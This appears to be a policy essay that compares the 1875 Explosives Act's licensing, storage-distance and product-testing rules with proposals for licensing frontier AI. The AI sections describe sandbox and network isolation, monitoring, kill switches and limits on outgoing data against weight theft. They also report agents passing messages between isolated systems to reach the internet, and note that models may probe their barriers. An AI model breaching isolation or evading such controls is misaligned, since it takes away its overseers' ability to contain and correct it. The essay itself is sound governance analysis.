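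| (a) Clear land around the site, or distances to other buildings | No equivalent | None |
| (b) Position and construction of buildings and mounds, and the distances between them | Network design: which machines can reach one another, the internet and the stored weights | Partial |
| (c) Each process and its place, and the places for ingredients and inflammable articles | Named machines for training, dangerous-capability tests and internal use, and a separate store for hazardous data | Good |
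| (d) Most powder and mixed ingredients in any building, machine or process at once | Most computation in one training run | Weak |
| (e) Position of each magazine | The servers that may hold finished weights | Good |
| (e) Most powder in each magazine | No equivalent | None |
| (f) Most workers in each building | No equivalent | None |
| (g) Special terms for local circumstances | Terms for a particular project, such as stopping training if a test reveals a listed ability | Good |

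The items with no equivalent in AI all depended on where an explosion would happen and how large it would be. Empty land around a data centre does not protect anyone from a model that a criminal runs elsewhere. A limit on the number of copies would achieve little, since a thief needs only one. The limit on workers reduced deaths if a building blew up. A training site could restrict how many people have access to the weights, but that would guard against theft.

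Section 6 also has no heading for how dangerous the finished product might be. It hardly needed one, because the dangers of gunpowder were well known. For a frontier model, this would be the most important heading, but the applicant could not fill it in reliably before training. A licence to train could set the security of the site, the tests to run and the results that would require the work to stop. A separate decision would be needed on whether the finished model was safe to use.

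The confirmation stage would work well for AI. Officials could compare the network with its plan, and try to break into it, before the company had trained anything worth stealing. The local hearing is harder to adapt. People near a powder mill bore most of its risk, but a model could harm people anywhere. A national period for public comment would therefore make more sense than a meeting in the nearest town.

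### Proposals for licensing AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), considered licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them, but thought that only the highest-risk activities would justify them. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then included licensing in a bipartisan framework.

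Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described something close to a premises licence. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need another to train a model there and would have to apply again before releasing it. He argued that controls on release alone would come too late for some risks, because a foreign state could steal a model from an insecure data centre as soon as training finished. He also described simpler versions, such as a single licence for the whole process or a release licence that depended on how the company had trained the model.

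By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether anyone outside a company should be able to stop a release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block deployment, while Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

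Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Developers would have to assess the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. They would publish risk reports at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review them.

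This still falls short of a licence, because the developer would not need permission before each release. Under the options that Anthropic sets out, an agency could step in if the developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if either the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, ban further releases until the problem was corrected or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests that the agency could be required to go to court for these remedies or barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

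The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when a regulator is slow or short of staff. Under the 1875 Act, a factory could not open while its application was unread, but if a regulator has only a power to block, a model goes on sale even if nobody has read the report on it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his essay of 30 November proposes legislation built on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

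- A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside every frontier developer.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
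- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a much more capable model could not help build its successors. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), he prefers to control the general pace by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, rather than by capping the computation that companies use. Parekh calls the combined powers to test and block "something close to a license to train". That is a fair description of their reach, although a company could apparently still begin training unless the government objected.

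Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. The 1875 Act also gave the Home Secretary plenty of discretion, but an official could at least measure the distance from a magazine to the nearest house. There is no comparable way to measure how likely a model is to escape its developer's control.

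On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own proposal, which called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, to be raised only as companies prove their safeguards. Parekh notes that they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three and a half years earlier, but now Anthropic's chief executive was the one asking for similar powers.

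### Executive Order 14409

The United States government has formally said that it is not creating a licensing system for AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. A developer could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified test of their cyber abilities. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

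Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives this chronology and argues that the review is voluntary "in name only", since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

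The charge has come from the right as well as from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. OpenAI complied over GPT-5.6 but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

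A White House official called the framework voluntary when announcing its completion, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reads the order as voluntary, and warns that it may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would soon have stopped one.

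The administration is right that the order does not make it an offence to release a model without review. But the critics better describe how the practice looked to a company in June 2026. A developer that has just seen the government remove a rival's product from the market will find it hard to treat the next request as optional. Still, the critics rely mainly on two cases within a month, which are weak evidence of a permanent system. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts.

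Secrecy is the larger problem. The White House finished the framework in August but had still not published it when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it in mid-October. A powder manufacturer in 1876 could not be sure that the Home Secretary would approve a draft licence, but the Act listed everything the draft had to contain, and the neighbours could attend a hearing. The framework gives the public neither a list of requirements nor a hearing. The Center for American Progress warns that a government could name one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the other, without anyone outside knowing.

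On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and that it too is voluntary. A compulsory system could still develop from the executive order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the government is building a test of when a model has become dangerous, which any workable licence would need.

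### Free speech

Courts in the United States could strike down a licensing law for AI on free speech grounds, an objection that licensing gunpowder did not obviously raise. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone may speak or publish.

The closest case concerns encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish a program, sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of a federal appeals court held that source code which people can read is protected speech. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked proper safeguards, such as court review. The decision is not binding, because the court later withdrew it for a rehearing and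 the government relaxed its rules, but legislators can still treat it as a warning.

Model weights probably have less protection as speech than source code does, because nobody can read them as an argument or a set of instructions. A court might well protect a researcher who describes an algorithm, or a person who writes an essay with a model, and still treat the weights as closer to a machine. A licence that covered only the weights would then be easier to defend than one that controlled research papers or what users may ask.

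Even if a court treated a model as speech, it could uphold a licensing law that had the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system of film censorship but explained how a lawful one might work. The censor would have to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof there, and the court would have to rule promptly. Anthropic has suggested similar procedures, with lawsuits by the agency and fast judicial review. A law that copied section 6, which let the Home Secretary refuse a licence without giving reasons, would be at serious risk of being struck down.

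Good procedure may not prevent officials from pressuring developers informally. The James Madison Institute objects that if the White House can block a developer's revenue, it can extract concessions, including on a model's output. It cites China, where a registration process for AI turned into a licensing regime and the government can now veto products and their output. A company in a hurry may change a model's answers rather than sue the government. To guard against this, Anthropic's framework forbids an agency to treat developers differently for reasons unrelated to the listed risks, which would help a company willing to go to court. The history of explosives gives little guidance here, because ministers had no political interest in what explosives contained.

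### Approval times and release dates

The other serious objection is that approval would take too long. The 1875 Act required at least a month's notice before the local hearing and set no deadline for the Home Secretary before or after the hearing. An applicant about to spend months putting up buildings could tolerate that, but frontier developers may release new versions only weeks apart. For a company with a six-week cycle, the 30 days allowed under Executive Order 14409 would take up more than two-thirds of the time between releases, although some of the review could run alongside the company's own tests.

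OpenAI waited twelve days between the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the government's permission for a general one. A delay of that length is unlikely to ruin a large company, but the figure comes from a single model and the government did not explain how it reached its decision. Smith thought speed might be the most important quality in an AI regulator, and warned that most of the necessary expertise was in industry and universities. An agency without enough engineers would have to choose between delaying everything and approving models it did not understand.

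The explosives law offers a partial answer. It licensed a powder mill's site rather than each barrel, and section 12 reserved the full procedure for changes that made the site materially more dangerous. An AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's security and testing arrangements once, then review only those models that went beyond what it had already accepted. Anthropic proposes a similar test for new public reports. A company would have to publish one if a model was materially more capable in a listed risk area than anything the company had released before, or if it had materially weaker safeguards. Routine updates would go ahead without a wait. Section 9 of the explosives law is a useful precedent for urgent repairs, such as fixing a security flaw, because it let a factory depart from its licence for a short time and report to an inspector if the change continued.

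This would save less time for AI than it did for gunpowder. Barrels of gunpowder were much alike, but a new frontier model is valuable largely because it can do more than the last one, so the releases that matter most to a company would often need review. Developers could also avoid review by releasing many small improvements, none of them material compared with the previous release. To prevent this, the law should require that each new model be compared with the last one the regulator examined.

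## Limiting how much is kept and how near it stands to people

Many of the general rules in the 1875 Act, such as the bans on matches and iron tools, aimed to stop gunpowder from exploding. The quantities and distances set in a licence were meant to limit the harm if it exploded anyway.

An explosion sends out a wave of compressed air that weakens quickly as it spreads. A blast that flattens a house at 100 feet may only break windows at half a mile. If the law limits how much explosive a building can hold and keeps houses a certain distance away, it limits the force that can reach those houses. This works whether the cause is lightning or a careless worker, and nobody has to estimate how likely an explosion is.

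### Limits inside the works

The Act's First Schedule, as published in the Irish Statute Book, set quantities for the powder mills that already existed in 1875. A hundredweight is 112 pounds.

| Stage of manufacture | Most powder at one time |
|---|---|
| Grinding the ingredients together under one pair of millstones | 50 pounds of sporting or government powder, 60 pounds of inferior kinds |
| Pressing the mixture into cakes | 10 hundredweight |
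| Corning, which breaks the cakes into grains | 12 hundredweight |
| Drying the grains in one stove | 50 hundredweight |

The smallest limit was for the mills, where heavy rollers worked the powder and explosions were common. An explosion of 50 pounds of powder might kill the man tending the mill but was unlikely to destroy the rest of the factory. Small magazines that served the press house and similar buildings had to stand at least 40 yards from them, and the main factory magazine at least 140 yards from every working building. Unlike the licences for new factories, the schedule did not limit the number of workers.

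Section 24 treated powder on its way in or out of a building as inside it while it was within 20 yards, so that a foreman could not get round the quantity limit by leaving a loaded cart at the door. The factory could bring a further load that close only if it stopped every machine and process in the building.

Shopkeepers had simpler limits. Under section 22 they could keep up to 50 pounds of gunpowder in an ordinary house, 100 pounds in a fireproof safe inside the house, and 200 pounds in a detached building or an outdoor safe away from the street.

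The schedule's rule for existing stores at mines and quarries was cruder because the required distance did not depend on the amount stored. A store of brick or stone could hold 4,000 pounds and any other store 300 pounds, but either kind generally had to be at least 200 yards from any inhabited house unless the occupier agreed in writing to a shorter distance. For new stores, section 16 let the government vary the permitted amount with the distance.

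### The cube-root rule

Modern quantity-distance rules, which set the least distance between a store and other buildings according to the amount stored, mostly follow a simple formula:

D = K × W^(1/3)

D is the minimum distance allowed and W is the weight of explosive. K depends on what stands nearby and how much damage the regulator will accept there. A larger K means a longer distance and less damage.

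The cube root comes from geometry. A ball of explosive twice as wide as another contains eight times as much material. Its blast has the same shape with every length doubled, so the large ball produces the same pressure at 800 feet as the small one does at 400 feet.

If the required distance in feet is 40 times the cube root of the explosive's weight in pounds, a store of 1,000 pounds needs 40 × 10 = 400 feet. A store of 8,000 pounds holds eight times as much but needs only twice the distance, 40 × 20 = 800 feet.

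These figures match the table now in force in the United States, *§ 555.218 Table of distances for storage of explosive materials*, from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). For stores with a mound or other screen between them and an inhabited building, the table follows K = 40 to within five feet for every quantity up to 10,000 pounds. Above that, it allows shorter distances, such as 900 feet for 16,000 pounds, where the formula gives about 1,010 feet.

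Britain's current distances are in *The Explosives Regulations 2014* (2014), which grade them by the construction of the store as well.

| Distance to an ordinary building | 1,000 pounds (454 kg) | 8,000 pounds (3,629 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with K = 40 | 400 feet (122 m) | 800 feet (244 m) |
| United States, with a mound | 400 feet (122 m) | 800 feet (244 m) |
| United States, without a mound | 800 feet (244 m) | 1,600 feet (488 m) |
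| Britain, brick store with a mound | 669 feet (204 m) | 1,076 feet (328 m) |
| Britain, metal store with a mound | 335 feet (102 m) | 1,076 feet (328 m) |

A British brick store holding 1,000 pounds of explosives needs twice the distance of a metal one, presumably because an explosion would throw out heavy pieces of brick. From about two tonnes upwards, the distances are the same. Distances for large British stores again follow the cube-root rule, though with K at about 56, so Britain and the United States use the same physics but accept different amounts of damage.

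K depends on what is nearby. For 1,000 pounds of explosives behind a mound, the American table requires 300 feet to a passenger railway (K = 30) but only 36 feet to another magazine (K = 3.6). At that distance the second magazine may be wrecked, but it should not explode. In Britain, 8,000 pounds in a brick store with a mound must be 109 metres from a footpath and 656 metres from a tall building with large areas of glass.

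The required distance also depends on the kind of explosive. ATF's *§ 555.219 Table of distances for storage of low explosives* covers materials that burn rather than detonate, such as gunpowder. It requires 75 feet between an inhabited building and 1,000 pounds, and 150 feet for 8,000 pounds. By that standard, the 200 yards (600 feet) in the 1875 schedule was more than gunpowder needed. It would have been about right for dynamite, since K = 40 gives 635 feet for 4,000 pounds.

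The formula also shows how badly placed the Silvertown factory was. It stood about 200 yards from dense housing, and at that distance K = 40 allows 3,375 pounds, or about 1.5 tonnes. More than thirty times that amount of TNT exploded there.

### Splitting a store

An owner without enough land for one store of 8,000 pounds might build eight magazines of 1,000 pounds each. Each magazine must then be 400 feet from the nearest house, instead of the 800 feet required for the single store, but only if an explosion in one cannot set off the others. Under the American table, the magazines must be at least 36 feet apart with mounds between them, or 72 feet without. If they are closer, the law treats them as a single store of 8,000 pounds. *The Explosives Regulations 2014* have the same rule.

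Splitting the stock among eight magazines makes the worst possible explosion smaller, but an explosion could now start in any of eight buildings. Scattering the magazines also puts more land at risk. The area within the required distance grows with the square of that distance, so each small magazine, which needs half the distance, endangers a quarter of the land that the single large one did, and all eight endanger twice as much in total. Keeping the magazines on one site, just far enough apart that one explosion would not set off the others, avoids most of this increase.

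The Institute of Makers of Explosives (2017), the American manufacturers' association, gives a harder example. A plant has 100,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate and two stores of the blasting mixture it makes from the nitrate and fuel oil, one of 2,500 pounds and one of 80,000. The stores are 20 to 50 feet apart with no mounds between them, close enough for each store of blasting mixture to set off its neighbours. The plant must therefore count them all, with the nitrate at half its weight because its blast is weaker, for a total of 132,500 pounds.

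If a four-foot bank of earth separates the nitrate from the other two stores, the nitrate is safe from them and no longer counts toward the total, which falls to 82,500 pounds. If a mound also shields the nearest house, the required distance falls from 1,890 feet to 1,730. Removing more than a third of the counted weight shortens the distance only modestly because the distance depends on the cube root of the weight.

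According to the institute, mounds stop flying fragments but hardly weaken the blast beyond a few tens of feet. They are therefore very useful between two magazines, where a hot fragment from one might set off the other, but much less useful for protecting a house a quarter of a mile away.

### A table built from accidents

The cube-root rule gives the shape of the curve but not the value of K, which American manufacturers found by studying past explosions. In 1909 the railways asked the manufacturers how far a magazine should be from a railway line, since most explosives travelled by rail and many magazines stood beside the tracks. According to *The American Table of Distances* (Hopler, 2007), a Colonel Dunn of the American Railway Association called the manufacturers to a conference on the subject.

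Massachusetts had already adopted its own table in 1904, with reference to earlier British work. The manufacturers' committee also looked at foreign rules but decided they did not suit American conditions. It collected almost fifty years of records of explosions in factories, stores and transport, involving amounts from very small to about a million pounds. Hamilton and Crull (2010), in *The History of Intraline Distance in the United States*, put the total at more than 200 accidents.

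For each explosion the committee needed to know how much had exploded and how far away it had done serious damage to buildings. It ignored broken windows, fallen plaster and other easily repaired damage because it believed people indoors were not in serious danger unless an integral part of the building gave way. Flying glass can blind or kill, so this was partly a judgement about how much harm was acceptable. The committee published the American Table of Distances for houses and railways in December 1910 and added distances for public roads in 1914. Reviews in 1919 and 1939 led to no significant changes.

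The distances between buildings within a factory came from a separate study. In 1923 Ralph Assheton compiled a report on more than 100 explosions in manufacturing plants between 1880 and 1916 and their effects on nearby buildings and workers. The report was apparently never published, but *A Modern Look at the Origins of Intra-plant Distance Tables* (Santis, 2010) identifies it as the source of the institute's first table for factory buildings, issued in 1926.

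The institute says that no magazine explosion has ever killed or seriously injured anyone "within the distances specified" by the table. This is the industry's own claim about a table it wrote. The institute also describes such explosions as extremely rare, so the table has had few real tests. The claim doesn't cover ammonium nitrate stored by itself. The institute's method assumes that a neighbouring explosion can set off nitrate but that nitrate cannot explode on its own. But the fertiliser depot in West, Texas, had no explosives next door when it blew up in 2013, close to houses, a school and a nursing home.

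Some regulators now prefer to calculate risk directly. Switzerland began doing so in the 1960s, and in 2007 the institute released software that combines the probability of an explosion with its predicted effects. This helps at a crowded site where no arrangement would meet the table's distances, but the result is only as reliable as the estimated probability. The old table doesn't need that estimate, which would be a great advantage in governing AI, because nobody knows how to estimate the probability there.

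### What to measure in an AI model

A similar rule for AI would need something measurable that predicts harm, as weight does for explosives. The obvious candidate is the computation used in training. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training computation rises, so a developer can use computation, like W, to make a forecast, in this case of the size of those errors before training starts. But their size does not show whether the model can break into a computer network or help someone grow a virus. Training methods also improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, whereas the power of a pound of TNT has not changed since 1910.

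OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses compute thresholds because the law does, but the company bases its own safety decisions on what models can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" capability must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with a "Critical" capability must also have them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

This resembles a table of distances with only two rows, which evaluators fill in by testing and judgement. It also lacks the cube-root rule's best feature, that engineers can use measurements of a small explosion to predict a large one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, explains that rigorous safety arguments are harder for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

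Even with a good measure, finding K would still be a problem. The manufacturers had more than 200 explosions to learn from, many of them disastrous, but AI developers have only a short record of much smaller incidents. Nobody would want to wait for disasters to provide more data.

The number of copies of a model working together is easier to limit. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes mathematics problem. OpenAI cites such large research projects as one reason for controlling research more tightly than public use. A licence could cap the number of agents in one isolated system, much as the 1875 Act capped the powder in one building. The cap would limit how much the agents could do before someone noticed a problem, though there is no formula for choosing the number.

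### Isolation during training

Isolation is the part of the explosives regime that AI developers have come closest to copying. In October 2026 OpenAI ended internet access for frontier models in training after a series of incidents, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the models now use a stored copy of the web. They can still learn to search and read, but their requests during training should not reach anyone outside the company.

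OpenAI described the wider system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, research models run inside three barriers. A sandbox limits which files and tools the model can use, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break through them. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. Staff can also halt research jobs from a central control system, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds.

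The rule about neighbouring magazines applies here almost unchanged. Two computer systems that can reach each other should count as one, even if they look separate on a plan. In July, OpenAI's agents used a shared internal service to pass messages between systems that the company had meant to keep apart, and to reach the internet. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI has since redesigned its network so that compromising one job does not by itself give access to the internet or to internal networks. An inspector could test this by taking control of one machine and trying to reach another.

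But a capable model, unlike gunpowder, may look for gaps in the barriers around it while pursuing some other task, and the better it is at hacking, the weaker any given barrier becomes. The explosives tables use the formula to set a longer distance for a larger charge. No formula shows how much stronger a sandbox must be for a model that is twice as good at finding software flaws. Until there is one, a regulator would have to rely on repeated attempts to break the barriers, with new attempts for each stronger model.

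The weights need protection from people as well. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed five security levels for model weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A licence could require a higher level for a more dangerous model, just as a larger explosives store needs more land around it. However, the levels are defined by the attackers they should stop, so a company cannot measure its own level directly, as it could measure a distance.

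Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's servers is a useful control that does depend on a physical quantity, the size of the model file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, which gives the people monitoring the servers far longer to notice. Anthropic began using limits of this kind in 2025. They work only while the file is large and the developer controls every route out, and an employee with a disk could avoid them altogether.

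### Use outside the isolated system

OpenAI reduces a new model's isolation before public release, when it first gives the model to its own staff for real work outside the research sandbox. The model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's internal messages and source code, and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. It relies less on isolation at this stage and more on the model's own behaviour, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. After public release, it also investigates suspicious accounts.

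A storage rule would therefore cover training and testing well, but staff use only in part. Section 24 of the 1875 Act offers a sensible way to handle a model's move from training and testing to staff use. It counted powder within 20 yards of a building as still inside. A regulator could likewise treat every system that a newly transferred model can reach as part of the licensed site, with the same duties to monitor the model and be able to stop it. This would discourage a company from connecting a new model to everything at once.

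When a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights on its own servers, it can still guard them, refuse customers and switch the model off. Those controls are worth having, and a law could require them, but the servers' distance from people does nothing to protect the public.

The quantity-distance rules have no useful equivalent for AI once a model's weights have been copied. An owner who divides 8,000 pounds of dynamite among eight magazines still has 8,000 pounds, but each magazine can do less damage than the original store. Eight copies of a model are each as capable as the original. Any limit based on where a model is kept can therefore work only while the developer still controls the weights.

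## Testing a product before it may be sold

Britain approved explosives as products, separately from the factories that made them, because a factory's licence and the empty land around it did not protect the miner who later used its explosives underground. A company could make or import an explosive for general sale only after the explosive had passed the Home Office's tests and the government had added it to the list of authorised explosives. As Cundill and Thomson explain, approval meant that an explosive was reasonably safe to carry, store and use in ordinary conditions. It did not show how well the explosive broke rock, which buyers could find out for themselves.

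The inspectors rejected almost every mixture based on potassium chlorate, which inventors kept proposing because it made violent explosives. Testers hit samples a glancing blow with a light wooden mallet, much as a miner might when ramming a charge into a hole. Many samples exploded when struck on a wooden floor, and nearly all did on a stone one. Some mixtures also grew more sensitive over several months of alternating damp and dry air, so a demonstration with fresh powder could be misleading. By the end of 1894 the inspectors had licensed only one chlorate mixture, Asphaline. It failed commercially because it was so bulky that miners had to drill very large holes for it.

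Impurities could make guncotton and nitroglycerine break down in storage, and a small unstable portion could set off everything around it. Inspectors used the heat test to detect this danger, which striking a sample with a mallet could not reveal. A chemist warmed a small sample to roughly 70 or 80°C in a tube, with a strip of paper treated with starch and potassium iodide hung above it. Fumes from a decomposing explosive discoloured the paper, and the sample failed if this happened too soon. A century after the Act, the Health and Safety Executive's *List of Authorised Explosives* (1976) still required every explosive of this class to pass a version of the test laid down in 1914. Blasting explosives made with nitroglycerine for use in Britain also had to stay unfrozen for ten days at −10°C, because thawing frozen dynamite had caused many accidents.

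Under section 43 of the 1875 Act, an Order in Council could ban an especially dangerous explosive, allow it only under licence, or attach conditions to making, keeping, importing, carrying or selling it. According to The Gazette, this section was the basis for the rule that private buyers of some explosives needed a police certificate. A ban could not override a continuing certificate, so the old factories kept their privileges here too. The power lasted in Great Britain until October 2014, according to the official legislation website.

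### Explosives for coal mines

Coal seams give off methane, which miners call firedamp, and cutting the coal fills the air with dust. The flame from a blasting charge can ignite either. Gunpowder was particularly dangerous because it burns slowly. The Colliery Guardian (1913) reported that a French committee had found that firedamp took about ten seconds to catch fire at 650°C. A flash that lasts a tiny fraction of a second therefore has to be far hotter to ignite it.

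In 1896 new mining legislation led the Home Office to build a test gallery at Woolwich, a tube two and a half feet wide that testers filled with coal gas and air. They sealed each explosive into a cannon with stemming, the inert packing miners put in a shot-hole, and fired it into the gas. *The Testing of Safety Explosives* (Lewes, 1913) traces the design to a gallery that mining engineers had built in Northumberland. Explosives that passed went on a separate "permitted list" for dangerous coal mines. An early version of the list, in The London Gazette's *Explosives in Coal Mines Order, 1896*, defined each product by its ingredients. Ammonite, for example, could contain no more than 89 parts of ammonium nitrate.

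Manufacturers complained about delay. In June 1901 an MP asked why some explosives that had passed testing since July 1900 were still waiting for the order allowing their use in mines, while their makers lost money on plant set up to produce explosives they could not sell (Hansard (1901)).

Miners and MPs complained that permitted explosives still gave off flame. According to Hansard (1904), the Home Office investigated one report and decided that the flame was harmless, but an MP replied that he had seen a long flame the week before. By 1911 one of the government's mines inspectors doubted that any explosive on the list was safe in all circumstances. The Home Secretary replied that nobody had ever claimed they were, and that mines could use them only under strict conditions, including the absence of gas (Hansard (1911)). He also hoped to introduce a harsher test.

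The harsher test began at Rotherham in 1913. The most common cause of ignitions was a blown-out shot, in which the charge blasts back out of the hole instead of breaking the coal. Testers therefore left out the stemming and fired directly into the gas, and then into coal dust. They looked for the largest charge that could be fired five times without igniting either, and rejected the explosive if that charge was less than 8 ounces.

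The United States started later, after coal-mine accidents killed 3,125 people in 1907. Congress paid for an investigation in 1908, and the Geological Survey built a gallery at Pittsburgh, a steel tube 100 feet long and more than 6 feet wide. Paper screens held the gas at one end, doors along the top released the pressure, and the staff watched through thick glass from 60 feet away.

Testers first measured each explosive's strength by firing it at a 31,600-pound mortar hung as a pendulum. For the gallery test, they used the amount that pushed the mortar as far as half a pound of standard dynamite did, so an explosive could not pass merely because it was weak. The pendulum's readings varied with the wind, the wear on the cannon and the person loading it. To reduce this error, the same person fired the new explosive and the standard dynamite on the same day, according to the U.S. Naval Institute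 (1910).

| Test | Mixture in the gallery | Charge | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh 1 | Air with 8 per cent gas | Equal to half a pound of dynamite, sealed with clay | No ignition in ten shots |
| Pittsburgh 2 | Air with 4 per cent gas, and 20 pounds of coal dust | The same | No ignition in ten shots |
| Pittsburgh 3 | Air and 40 pounds of coal dust | The same | No ignition in ten shots |
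| Pittsburgh 4 | As in test 2 | One and a half pounds, unsealed | No ignition |
| Rotherham | Air with 15.5 per cent coal gas; separately, 120 ounces of coal dust | At least 8 ounces, unsealed | No ignition of either in five shots |

By May 1909, twelve manufacturers had submitted 29 explosives to the Pittsburgh testing station, and only 17 had passed (Wilson (1910), *Federal Investigations of Mine Accidents, Structural Materials, and Fuels*). Many of those that failed had been on sale as "safety" explosives. Their makers withdrew them and used the results to make safer versions. By March 1913, the station had received 209 explosives for testing and had 97 on its list of permissible explosives (Hall and Howell (1913), *Tests of Permissible Explosives*).

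The federal government could not force mines to use the listed explosives, because the states regulated mining. It sent the results to state inspectors, and three of the largest coal-producing states soon banned all other explosives from gassy or dusty mines. It also brought miners to public demonstrations. Scientific American's *The First National Mine-Safety Demonstration* describes one in which black powder set off a violent explosion in the gallery, while an equally strong charge of an approved explosive did not ignite the gas.

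Approval covered a particular product used in a particular way. At Pittsburgh, the explosive on sale had to match the sample "in all respects", and miners had to use a strong enough detonator and no more than a pound and a half of explosive per shot. Under section 106 of the British Act, as given in the Irish Statute Book, an explosive that no longer matched its official definition, even because it had deteriorated in storage, no longer counted as that explosive. Inspectors could therefore check later samples by taking a cartridge from a mine and having a chemist compare it with the approved recipe, without test-firing it.

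### What the galleries missed

Ten shots are not many. If an explosive has a probability p of igniting the gas each time, its chance of passing a test of n shots is

(1 − p)^n.

An explosive that ignites the gas one time in ten would pass a ten-shot test 35 per cent of the time, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35. Even if none of the ten shots ignites the gas, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of ignition per shot is below about 26 per cent. The testers compensated by making the conditions much worse than a miner should ever meet, with more gas than any mine should contain when someone fires a shot. This is a sensible way to learn more from a few trials, provided that the testers know which conditions are worse.

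Whether an explosive passed could depend on the width of the test cannon's bore. Lewes describes one that could pass with a charge of 1,000 grams in a wide bore, because the hot gases cooled as they expanded. In a narrow bore that the cartridges nearly filled, 735 grams ignited the gas and only 130 grams ignited coal dust. The Rotherham cannon had a fairly wide bore, and cartridges usually fit a miner's hole more closely. This made the test easier to pass, although firing without stemming, the material packed in to seal the hole, made it harsher.

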